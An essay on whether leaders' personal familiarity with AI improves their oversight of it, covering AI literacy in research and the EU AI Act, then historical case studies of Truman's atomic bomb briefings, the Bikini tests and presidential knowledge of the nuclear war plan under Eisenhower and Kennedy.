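# How Leaders' Own Knowledge and Use of AI Affects Their Oversight of AI Risk

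## What it means for a leader to know a technology, and what good oversight is

Oversight of a technology means setting limits on it, checking that people keep to them, and acting when they do not. Presidents, ministers, legislators and company directors do this work for artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them had not studied computing before taking office. Some use chatbots (conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude) every day. Others do not use them, by choice, out of habit, or because their office does not provide one. American lawmakers publicly disagree about whether someone who regulates AI must have used it.

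Other fields do not settle whether overseers need first-hand experience of what they oversee. A drug regulator does not need to have taken a drug, because she can learn far more from a clinical trial than from taking it herself. But few passengers would want cockpit rules written entirely by people who had never sat in a cockpit. First-hand experience may matter most where formal testing is weakest, and the testing of AI systems is still new. However, using a technology is different from knowing it, and whether knowledge improves oversight depends on the kind of knowledge and on what counts as improvement.

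### AI literacy in research and in law

The knowledge and skill a person needs to use AI systems, judge their output and understand their limits and risks is usually called AI literacy. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) reviewed 150 documents, including textbooks, university syllabuses and opinion polls, and defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. It lists 17 competencies under five headings: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

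According to the list, an AI-literate person can tell which technologies contain AI, knows that people choose and tune the models, understands that training examples shape the results, and can describe the main ethical disputes. Two of the competencies are especially relevant to legislators: telling the problems AI handles well from those it handles badly, and imagining future applications and their effects, which Long and Magerko connect to long-term policy decisions. None of this requires writing code, and most of the list has little to do with operating a product. But the knowledge goes out of date. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction. A minister who learned that then and has learned nothing since would badly misjudge today's systems.

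The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected people to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm (point 56 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). Providers develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers use them in their work. This definition fits a person deciding whether to use a system better than it fits a person deciding what a developer may build.

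Article 4 of the Act creates a duty based on this definition, but the duty is now weaker than it was. The original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and added that providers and deployers need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The preamble says that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms, though AI literacy should remain a strategic priority. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

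Article 4 mentions neither ministers nor company directors, so any answer about whether the duty covers them is an inference. Public authorities count as deployers, so a ministry that uses an AI system has to support the AI literacy of the people who work with it. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission interprets the duty as covering anyone in the organisation "directly dealing with an AI system". That guidance concerns the older text, but the new one describes the same group of people. The duty therefore probably covers a minister who drafts letters with the ministry's chatbot or a director who uses the company's, but probably not a minister who writes AI law without using an AI system or a director who only approves the budget for one. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so the duty does not cover chatting with an AI system at home.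 Even where the duty applies, it falls on the ministry or the company, so a minister who learns nothing has not broken it.

The law therefore requires the most knowledge from people who operate AI and may require none from those who make decisions about it. *Building AI literacy* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes further, advising that board members themselves need sufficient knowledge of how AI works and of its risks and opportunities. One of the Act's recitals (printed beside Article 4 by Mishcon de Reya) also names democratic control among the purposes of AI literacy. This suggests that elected politicians need it too.

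### Five ways of knowing

A leader can get to know a technology by using a product, taking technical training, watching a demonstration, hearing a briefing, or relying on advisers. Use and demonstrations give first-hand knowledge, and so does training when it involves real work on a system. Briefings and advisers give the leader someone else's account.

Leaders can learn about AI through use, training, demonstrations, briefings and advisers, and each reveals different things. Use shows how a product behaves on the user's own tasks, including how it fails at them. Training explains how the technology works, including why a program that learned to predict text may invent a court case. A demonstration can show something the leader could never try alone, such as an unreleased model breaking into a test network, but someone else chooses what to show and what to leave out. A briefing can cover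 facts that the leader would not learn from using or watching a product, such as test results, incident reports and the plans of rival states, but its quality depends on the briefer. Advisers differ from briefers mainly in that they remain available for later questions. A leader who relies on advisers needs skill in choosing them and in noticing when they disagree.

A hypothetical minister has used a chatbot for two years to draft her speeches. She knows its tone, can spot a padded paragraph, and once caught it making up a statistic. But she does not know where its developer got the training text or which tests it ran before release. She has never watched an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. No official has briefed her on frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released.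 Nobody in her office can judge the quality of a developer's safety report. On most questions a regulator has to decide, she is about as well prepared as a colleague who has never used a chatbot, and she may be worse off if she believes she is better prepared.

Some evidence suggests that her gaps are common. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to scenarios from a set of 24, which covered 12 kinds of failure and had been checked by eight experts. Participants widely knew about failures that show up in the output, such as hallucination, the confident statement of things that are false. They were often unaware of failures in how developers collect data or decide on a release. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use the tool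 competently and still not know about harmful practices in its making. The participants were members of the public, but holding office would not obviously fill these gaps. Technical skill can also leave gaps, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an employee who can build an AI system but has little awareness of its ethical implications.

How an AI system appears to users is a poor guide to how it works. Long and Magerko describe two ways its appearance can mislead. In the Eliza effect, a system that uses simple techniques looks complex, and people credit it with far more intelligence than it has. In the Tale-Spin effect, a system with complex inner workings looks much simpler than it is. Users often cannot learn how such a system works just by interacting with it. A leader who spends an hour using an AI system could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

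### Judging oversight

Judging whether familiarity makes oversight better or worse requires a standard that does not assume the answer. Four tests seem fair to leaders with very different opinions.

Good oversight depends partly on asking questions whose answers could change the decision. One such question for a supplier is "What result would have stopped you from releasing it?", which a leader can ask without having used the product. The answer to "Is it safe?" rarely changes a decision, because every supplier has a reply ready.

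Good oversight includes detecting false assurance, meaning comfort that the evidence does not support. It may come from a salesman, an official who wants the meeting to end, or a procedure that only looks like a check. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, warn that human overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because their presence creates a false sense of legitimacy. Their warning is about people who supervise a system's individual decisions, but it also applies to parliaments and boards. If no member at a hearing can tell a good answer from a bad one, the hearing may reassure the public more than it should.

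A leader's estimate of a risk should be judged by what anyone could have known at the time, but hindsight makes this hard. Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, can be measured only over many judgements. If a minister gives each of twenty possible accidents a 10 percent chance, about two should happen, and if eight do, she underestimated the risks. A single accident that she had rated at 10 percent is very weak evidence that she judged badly.

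Good oversight requires a leader to act in time as well as estimate the risk well. Eguiluz and colleagues discuss why this is difficult, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, change is easy but few people can see the need for it. Later the need is plain, but change has become slow and expensive. Waiting usually improves the estimate but makes it harder to act on, so a leader who waits for certainty can judge the risk correctly and still fail by acting too late.

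Supporting a particular policy is not a test of good oversight. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regulation is the foundation of innovation, and they criticise the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. A leader could reach either position with or without asking hard questions and making an honest estimate of the risk. Two leaders who agree on the probability of a harm can also differ over how much of it to accept for a given benefit. If we judged oversight by policy agreement, research on familiarity would show only which leaders share our politics. Suppose leaders who use chatbots tended to vote against new rules. Supporters of the rules would conclude that chatbot use damages judgement, and opponents would conclude that it improves judgement, without either side learning anything about oversight.

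### How familiarity could help, and how it could mislead

The first argument for familiarity is that it makes AI's risks concrete. Most readers of a briefing paper pass over a line like "The system may generate inaccurate content." A leader who has watched a chatbot invent a quotation from one of her own speeches knows what that line means and how convincing the invention looks. The same experience should make her harder to sell to, because she can compare a supplier's claims with what the product did when she used it. If she gives each new model the same hard task, she may also get a sense of how quickly the failures disappear, which is difficult to convey in a memo.

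Each of these advantages has a drawback. A leader's sense of the pace of progress depends on the task. One who only asks for polite emails will see almost no progress, because older models already wrote them well. Experience with a product can also make leaders overconfident about subjects unrelated to it. A leader whose only experience of AI is a chatbot that plans holidays may wrongly generalise from it to what an unreleased frontier model can do with a power grid. Using AI can also make a leader dependent on the supplier. A minister whose office relies on one company's chatbot has a practical reason to avoid conflict with that company, and if the company also trained her staff, much of what she knows about the chatbot's risks came from the company. People may also accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

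Comfort with a technology may be the least visible distortion. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily and whether the hazard was familiar. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme for being involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Work in this tradition reduced such ratings to two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Lay people judge hazards riskier when they are dreaded or unfamiliar, although dread matters more.

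Applied to AI, the finding suggests that daily use could make the technology feel safer without reducing the danger. This is reasonable but not yet established, because Slovic and his colleagues compared different hazards rather than tracking how a person's perception of one hazard changes with familiarity. A drop in perceived risk may also be a correction, if the earlier fear was too great. And use might not change a leader's dread at all if she dreads a future system rather than the chatbot she uses.

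### Selection effects and single cases

Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of attitudes to ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. This could be because knowledge makes people wary and use makes them keen, but it could just as well be because worried people read up on a technology and hopeful people try it. The second explanation would be a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because people who use or study a technology already differed from those who do not.

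Self-selection can have a large effect. Imagine a parliament of 100 members, 40 of them keen on AI and 60 wary, where using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. Suppose 32 of the keen members and 12 of the wary ones use chatbots. A survey would then find that 32 of the 44 users are keen (73 percent), compared with 8 of the 56 non-users (14 percent). That gap could be mistaken for strong evidence that using chatbots makes members keen on AI. Studies of courses and demonstrations have the same problem whenever leaders choose whether to attend.

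A further difficulty with historical evidence is that we cannot rerun events to isolate a cause. Eguiluz and colleagues point out that an air passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and that the odds in the United States or the European Union have lately been about 1 in 29 million. They say that regulation contributed to this, which is surely right. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, and we cannot measure the regulators' share without seeing how aviation would have developed without them. Isolating a cause is even harder with one leader and one decision. A president who sees a weapon tested and then changes policy has usually also read the newspapers, lost or gained a trusted adviser, and watched a rival state do something alarming, any of which could have influenced the decision.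 Historians also tend to write about the briefings that led up to dramatic decisions, and seldom about those after which nothing happened.

Some evidence is better than this. Comparing a diary entry or recorded vote from before the demonstration with one from just after it at least shows that the leader's view changed, and when. Two leaders who held the same office and faced much the same choice with different knowledge can be roughly compared. A lottery for places on a course would give the best evidence, though nobody has yet used one to decide which presidents are briefed. If officials win places by chance, those who attend should be similar beforehand, on average, to those who miss out, so a later difference between their decisions points to the course.

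## The atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946: Truman's briefings and Congress at the Bikini tests

President Harry Truman learned about the atomic bomb from advisers in 1945, a few months before the United States used it on Japan. Members of Congress saw it explode for themselves in the Pacific in 1946, while Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should control it.

### What Truman knew before Hiroshima

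Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. As a senator in 1943, he had led an inquiry into war spending that came close to one of the project's plants, but he left the plant alone when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to. Nobody briefed him on the project during his twelve weeks as vice president.

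Truman's first full briefing came on 25 April, from Stimson and from General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Stimson brought three pages on what the bomb meant for the world, and Groves brought 23 on its history, how it worked, the factories and the plan for using it. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Wellerstein is wary of Groves's later recollections, but hardly anyone could have absorbed that much new material in the time.

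Truman did learn the most general facts. Stimson told him that the bomb was the most terrible weapon in history, that the American monopoly would not last, and that modern civilisation might not survive if the weapon spread unchecked. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and that later ones might reach 100,000, but a president could not tell from these figures who lived at the target.

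The people choosing the targets knew they were choosing cities. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein describes the committee of officers and scientists that met in April 1945 and asked for "large urban areas of not less than 3 miles in diameter". In May its members discussed what height of explosion would flatten the most light buildings, such as houses. Kyoto, with more than a million people, was then first on the list, and Hiroshima was second. Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, the old imperial capital, and pressed the point with Truman for the last time on 24 July, during the Potsdam conference. He wrote in his diary that destroying Kyoto could leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war.

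In his diary for 25 July, however, Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "soldiers and sailors" rather than at women and children, and he called the target "a purely military one". Hiroshima was a city with an army headquarters, but most of the people in it were civilians.

Wellerstein thinks that Truman believed what he wrote, because Stimson had contrasted Kyoto with the other targets so strongly that Truman thought he had chosen a military base over a city. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein argues that the president learned the truth only on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, and that the bombing of Nagasaki the next day surprised him. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July may have added to the confusion. It gave dates only for the type of bomb already tested, one around 6 August and another around 24 August. An untested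 uranium bomb would also be ready in early August, so two bombs were coming within days of each other, but Truman could easily have expected only one.

### Evidence for and against the misunderstanding

On 10 August Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready to use within about a week. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the report that the bomb could not be used "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to the diary of Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. He said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids". His words suggest that he had just learned what the bombs did, but Japan had also offered that day to surrender if the emperor could keep his position, and a president might well hold back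 a third bomb for that reason alone.

Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the July diary differently. Truman may have been consoling himself, or writing the version he wanted posterity to have. He later exaggerated his role, speaking in December 1945 of the "terrible" decision he had made at Potsdam. The National Security Archive (2017), a research group that publishes declassified records, notes that he had only agreed with Stimson, Groves and others on using the bomb, and that his real contribution was to support sparing Kyoto. The War Department also wanted every public statement to describe its targets as military, so Truman's announcement that Hiroshima was "a military base" is weak evidence of what he believed. The historian Peter Kuznick holds that Truman had heard the warnings and understood the bomb's apocalyptic implications. Kuznick may be right without refuting Wellerstein,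 since Truman could have believed that the bomb might end civilisation and still been mistaken about its first target.

A conversation on 6 June is harder to reconcile with the misunderstanding. Stimson told Truman that he did not want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities, and that he feared the air force would leave Japan too ruined for the new weapon to show its strength against "a fair background". An attentive listener would have taken that background to be a city. Truman laughed and said he understood.

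Truman's letter of 9 August to Senator Richard Russell no longer fits Wellerstein's account, though it was part of his original evidence. Truman wrote that he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and had a humane feeling for Japan's women and children. Wellerstein's blog presents this as a sign that Truman still thought he was hitting military targets. The letter cannot show that if Truman learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city. The diary entry remains the best evidence that Truman misunderstood, because it was private and he wrote it before he had anything to excuse. It makes this plausible, perhaps more likely than not.

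If Wellerstein is right, knowing more physics would not have corrected Truman's mistake, and a vivid account of the first test, in the New Mexico desert, did not correct it either. Truman received Groves's report of the test on 21 July with intense interest. Stimson recorded that it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence", and Winston Churchill thought it made him firmer with the Soviets. Four days later Truman wrote the entry about soldiers and sailors. He could have exposed the mistake by asking how many people lived in Hiroshima, but nobody around him had much reason to prompt the question. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) quotes the book's description of a project that was "essentially self-sustaining" and neither sought nor required the president's input. On his blog, Wellerstein also blames Truman, calling him very incurious about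 nuclear matters.

Truman's later conduct suggests that the lesson lasted. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders pushed for custody of the bombs. Truman refused, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women and children. According to Ross, he gave up part of this position during the Korean War, when he handed the military a small number of bombs at about the time he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, but he kept the sole authority to order their use. Later presidents inherited that authority, along with briefings on the war plan. Truman also approved the hydrogen bomb. Knowing what had happened at Hiroshima cannot fully explain his refusal in 1948, because the generals who wanted custody knew about it too.

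### Two explosions at Bikini

In July 1946 the army and navy exploded two atomic bombs among more than 90 unmanned ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after moving the 167 people who lived there to another atoll. The navy hoped to show that ships could survive an atomic attack, and the army's air leaders hoped to show the opposite. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, told Truman that calculations and model tests would produce better data.

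The organisers of the Bikini tests, called Operation Crossroads, also wanted an audience. According to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*, more than a hundred reporters attended, along with officials from eleven countries. Four senators and nine representatives watched the first test. The museum says Truman had postponed it by six weeks so that members of Congress could come. The National Security Archive (2016) attributes the delay to a clash between the original date and United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy.

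On 1 July a bomber dropped the first bomb, Able. It missed its target ship by at least 1,500 feet and exploded about 520 feet above the lagoon with the force of 23,000 tons of TNT, sinking five ships and damaging some 40 more. The reporters, on ships 20 miles away, felt no shock wave and treated it as a virtual dud. David Bradley, a doctor who monitored radiation at the tests, was also miles from the target. Rauner Library's *Operation Crossroads* (2012) quotes his log: "We saw no flash through our goggles, and felt no impact."

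The disappointment had physical causes. Blast pressure falls steeply with distance, the dark goggles blocked most of the light, and a warship is far stronger than a wooden house. The most lethal effect, radiation, was also invisible. A few weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's evaluation board concluded in a top secret report that gamma rays and neutrons would have killed everyone on ships within a mile.

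Seeing the ships up close changed some people's impressions but not everyone's. TimeGhost's *Operation Crossroads*, a transcription of 1946 newspapers, includes a report by a correspondent who boarded the cruiser Pensacola and found "a charred and blistered shambles". General Anthony McAuliffe toured the fleet and said, "I hope I never see another one like that thing." He thought a few such bombs on American cities would make even the United States stop fighting. Senator Guy Cordon of Oregon, who had also seen the bombed ships, was impressed by how little of the wood had charred. He joked that he would understand the test better if he could talk to one of the goats he saw calmly eating hay on deck.

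Cordon saw the test animals himself, but too early to judge the effects of radiation. One goat, which reporters called Gus, had faced the first boarding party on the battleship Nevada without blinking, but it was dead within two weeks, according to a later report transcribed by TimeGhost. By 16 July, according to another report from TimeGhost, 15.3 percent of the test animals had died, and the commander, Vice Admiral William Blandy, expected radiation to kill more over the next three months.

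A commission appointed by Truman and led by Senator Carl Hatch replied that the critics had watched from a "conservatively safe distance". This correction may have reached fewer people than the first reports. William Laurence, the *New York Times* science reporter, had seen the New Mexico test and flown on the Nagasaki mission. After returning from Bikini, he wrote that the public had lost much of its awe of the bomb and instead felt a relief that had no basis in reality. This was one observer's impression, but few journalists had a better basis for comparison.

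In the Baker test on 25 July, a bomb of the same design and power exploded 90 feet under water. It threw up a column of about a million tons of water more than a mile high. The water trapped much of the radioactive debris that an air burst would have carried away, and a radioactive mist rolled over the fleet. Four days later, inspectors still could not safely stay aboard the ships near the centre for any useful length of time. Every pig aboard the target ships died within a month. The evaluation board called the vessels "radioactive stoves", which would have killed their crews with "invisible and painless but deadly radiation". About a third of the American journalists had left after the Able test, and only one senator and five representatives saw Baker.

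Blandy misjudged the danger, although he had commanded both tests, and had sailors clean the ships so that the navy could use them again. Stafford Warren, his radiation safety adviser, kept telling him to stop, but the navy's officers did not grasp that a spotless deck could be dangerous. Blandy gave way on 10 August, after many of his men had worked among radioactive material. Scientists had foreseen much of this before they had seen an underwater nuclear explosion. Henry Newson, a group leader at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had written that the water would be "a witch's brew", with enough plutonium near the surface to poison the whole of the American armed forces at their wartime peak. The intensity of the contamination still surprised the experts, but calculation had predicted the danger better than people could judge it by sight.

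### Whether Bikini influenced the Atomic Energy Act

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a week after the Baker test. The Act moved authority over atomic energy from the army to a commission of five civilians. The dates mostly suggest that the tests did not influence this change.

The fight over control had begun the previous autumn. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the army backed the May-Johnson bill, while scientists campaigned against it because they said it gave the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon submitted his committee's report on a later, rival bill on 19 April 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate passed it on 1 June, a month before the Able test. The House Military Affairs Committee finished its hearings on 26 June, also before Able.

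Able is harder to rule out as an influence on the House vote, which came on 20 July, between the two explosions. Members had by then seen summaries of the official findings on Able. But when the bill stalled around 12 July, the Associated Press attributed the delay to a report by an investigator for the House Un-American Activities Committee. The investigator said that security officers at Oak Ridge, one of the bomb project's main sites, thought the country was in danger. Representative Charles Elston of Ohio argued that the secret was safe as long as the army kept the bomb. Some members may still have had Able in mind when they voted, and it could have pushed them either way. A member unimpressed by the bomb might have seen less need for military control, or less need for any law at all.

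The Baker test could have affected only the last few days of work on the bill. Time magazine reported that senators led by Arthur Vandenberg made the House give up the military representative it had put on the commission. Most senators had by then wanted an all-civilian commission for weeks or months, so Baker isn't needed to explain the result. Travelling to the tests also took legislators away from Washington. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a member of Truman's evaluation commission, flew to New Zealand between the explosions, while opponents of the bill were trying to delay it in the House.

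Baker may have had more influence on the testing programme itself. The navy had planned a third, deeper explosion, which never took place. The National WWII Museum attributes this to Truman's reaction to the contamination. But according to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs postponed it indefinitely because officials saw no military value in it and wanted Los Alamos to work on smaller bombs.

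### Harold Agnew's proposal

Harold Agnew, a physicist who flew on the Hiroshima mission and directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, proposed requiring the world's leaders to watch a multi-megaton bomb explode in the open air every five years. He expected this to speed up arms control. The bomb would have been about a hundred times as powerful as Able or more, too large for observers to dismiss as a dud. Seeing it might have helped leaders understand the word "megaton" after years of reading it in briefing papers.

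However, the organisers would have had to keep the leaders safe. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a bomb 100 times as powerful does the same damage about 4.6 times as far away. A more powerful bomb would have produced a larger fireball and longer-lasting light and heat, but the leaders would have stood further back, still at a "conservatively safe distance". People who demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to officials face a similar constraint.

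Bikini also gives little reason to expect that watching a nuclear test makes people favour arms control. Observers may see a rival's bomb more as a threat to counter than as a danger both sides share. The Joint Chiefs' evaluation board studied the tests for more than a year and concluded that nuclear war could depopulate vast areas. It then recommended American superiority in atomic weapons and asked Congress to let presidents wage preventive war on countries that were acquiring them. Simon Alexandrov, a Soviet observer who was in charge of uranium for his country's bomb project, told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid".

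The demonstrations would have been harmful too. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test at Bikini yielded 15 megatons instead of the five its designers expected, and contaminated islands across 100 miles. A 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests. Film is a much cheaper substitute, and may even be better than watching from a distance. A critic for Washington's *Evening Star* who saw newsreels of Able found the explosion as awesome as anything he had seen on a screen, and wondered what the disappointed correspondents had been expecting.

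Watching a test, on film or in person, would not have corrected the mistake that Wellerstein attributes to Truman, because nobody lives at a test site. To learn about the bomb's effects on residents, investigators in Japan after the war used elementary school records to work out what share of the children had died at each distance from the explosion.

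## American presidents and the nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1984

Truman may not have known that his first atomic target was a city, but later presidents received estimates of how many millions of people a nuclear war would kill. From 1960 the United States had one plan for fighting such a war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which set the targets and timing of strikes by bombers, missiles and submarines. Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan each learned about it in a different way. Several found the plan alarming, but it changed slowly and much less than they wanted.

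### What the plan ordered

Before 1960, several American commanders planned their own nuclear attacks, often on the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined these attacks. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, also led the Strategic Air Command, which operated the air force's long-range bombers and missiles. The historian William Burr notes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) that officers from this command made up most of the planning staff in Omaha, Nebraska.

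The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) is the text of a briefing Kennedy heard on 13 September 1961 about the first version of the plan. The planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets, reduced them to 3,729 installations, and grouped these around 1,060 aiming points. If a Soviet attack came with 15 minutes' warning, 1,004 bombers and missiles could leave immediately with 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more to prepare, 2,244 could carry 3,267. The plan's 14 "options" reflected how long the forces had to get ready, not what a president might want to achieve.

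*U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, also gives estimates of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. The plan covered China even if China took no part in the war. According to Burr, the radiation would have exceeded limits that the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, had set themselves.

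A president could in principle order less than the full plan. Kennedy's briefers told him he could spare most targets in Eastern Europe, or forbid direct attacks on cities. But they warned of "grave risks", because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". The first weapons would destroy air defences so that later bombers could get through, and nobody could quickly rework the plan once the order had gone out. Fallout from strikes on military targets would kill many millions anyway, and the Soviets might not notice that the Americans had spared their cities.

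Some of these arguments were good, but a president had no independent way to test them. There was no rival plan for comparison, and the people who had written the existing plan were also the best able to calculate the drawbacks of changing it. They also kept the details from most civilian officials.

### Eisenhower sends his science adviser to Omaha

Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and had helped set the plan's aims. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) traces those aims to a November 1958 briefing by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that estimated both sides' losses in a nuclear war. In its scenario, American retaliation killed 196 million people within 30 days. Eisenhower thought this was about enough and saw no reason to require "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union",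 so he asked which kinds of target would best deter an attack. The resulting study recommended targeting a mix of military sites and cities, with a 90 percent probability of achieving the intended damage. Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960, and the study became the basis of the SIOP.

The navy suspected that the air force would use the plan to justify buying more weapons, and it helped persuade Eisenhower to have someone inspect the work. He sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the explosives for the first plutonium bomb. Kistiakowsky's colleague George Rathjens described the inspection in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). With time left over in Omaha, Rathjens asked for an atlas and picked the Soviet city that looked most like Hiroshima. The plan assigned it one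 weapon of at least four megatons, about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each.

Rathjens recalled that the planners wanted a 97 percent chance of destroying each of many targets, although each weapon had perhaps a 50 to 70 percent chance of getting through. If the chance is 60 percent, any weapon that arrives destroys the target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. That is 60 percent for one weapon, 84 for two, 94 for three and just over 97 for four. Rathjens thought the Pentagon had asked for about 90 percent, which three weapons would have satisfied, and that the planners in Omaha had treated this as a minimum. Under these assumptions, the seemingly technical change from 90 to 97 percent adds a fourth bomb to the attack on a city.

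In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky also wrote that the computer calculations the briefers had emphasised seemed "of very secondary importance" because so many steps depended on judgement. He found that the staff had redone two important parts by hand. He warned that the same methods might later produce "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons. He still called the plan the best anyone could expect in the circumstances, and advised Eisenhower to put it into effect and leave improvements to later versions.

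Rathjens remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset by their report and worried about Power. He expected the president to replace Power within a week, but nothing happened. Rathjens blamed this mainly on Eisenhower's temperament, but he was recalling events from 26 years earlier, and Kistiakowsky's advice is a simpler explanation for why the plan went ahead. Eisenhower also had little time to act, with less than eleven weeks left in office when the inspectors left Omaha on 5 November 1960. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs approved the plan on 2 December.

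### Kennedy's questions

Kennedy heard the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's next scenario on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In the scenario, a Soviet surprise attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans, and American retaliation killed 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this briefing.

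The more useful criticism came from Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff. In September he wrote 31 pages on why the SIOP did not suit a crisis over Berlin. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary, which the State Department published in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. The summary called SIOP-62 a "rigid, all-purpose plan" and "a blunt instrument". Once the first wave had left, commanders could not recall only part of it. A false alarm that sent the bombers out and back would weaken American forces for some time.

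Kaysen's alternative was a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that threatened the United States. He thought it would kill fewer people and give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. Understanding the plan's faults did not lead him to reject nuclear war altogether. A smaller attack might also have been easier for a president to order.

Taylor gave Kennedy a list of questions for Power, and Kennedy had him send it. The list is in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. One question, about what would happen if the enemy surrendered, was "I assume I can stop the strategic attack at any time ... Is this correct?" Another was whether Power could hold back the remaining weapons once the first had destroyed a target. Taylor also wanted Power to distinguish the controls that existed from those he planned, because the briefing had blurred them. These were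 good questions because each had a definite answer, and a bad answer would have been a reason to change the plan.

The brief record of Kennedy's meeting with Power on 20 September contains almost nothing about them. Power spoke instead about Soviet missiles. Photographs had shown 20 launch pads, but he said there might be many times more, because usable photographs covered only a tenth of the country. He also said that the United States should strike first if nuclear war was inevitable. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed his figures in front of the president. An intelligence estimate issued the next day put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, although air force intelligence thought there were about 50. Kennedy could see that Power's number was doubtful without knowing how to read a reconnaissance photograph, because two other generals had said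 so.

Lemnitzer replied in October and, according to Burr (2001) in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, saw little value in the criticism. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence", said that more flexibility would have to wait for forces that could survive a Soviet attack, and promised improvements in the next version.

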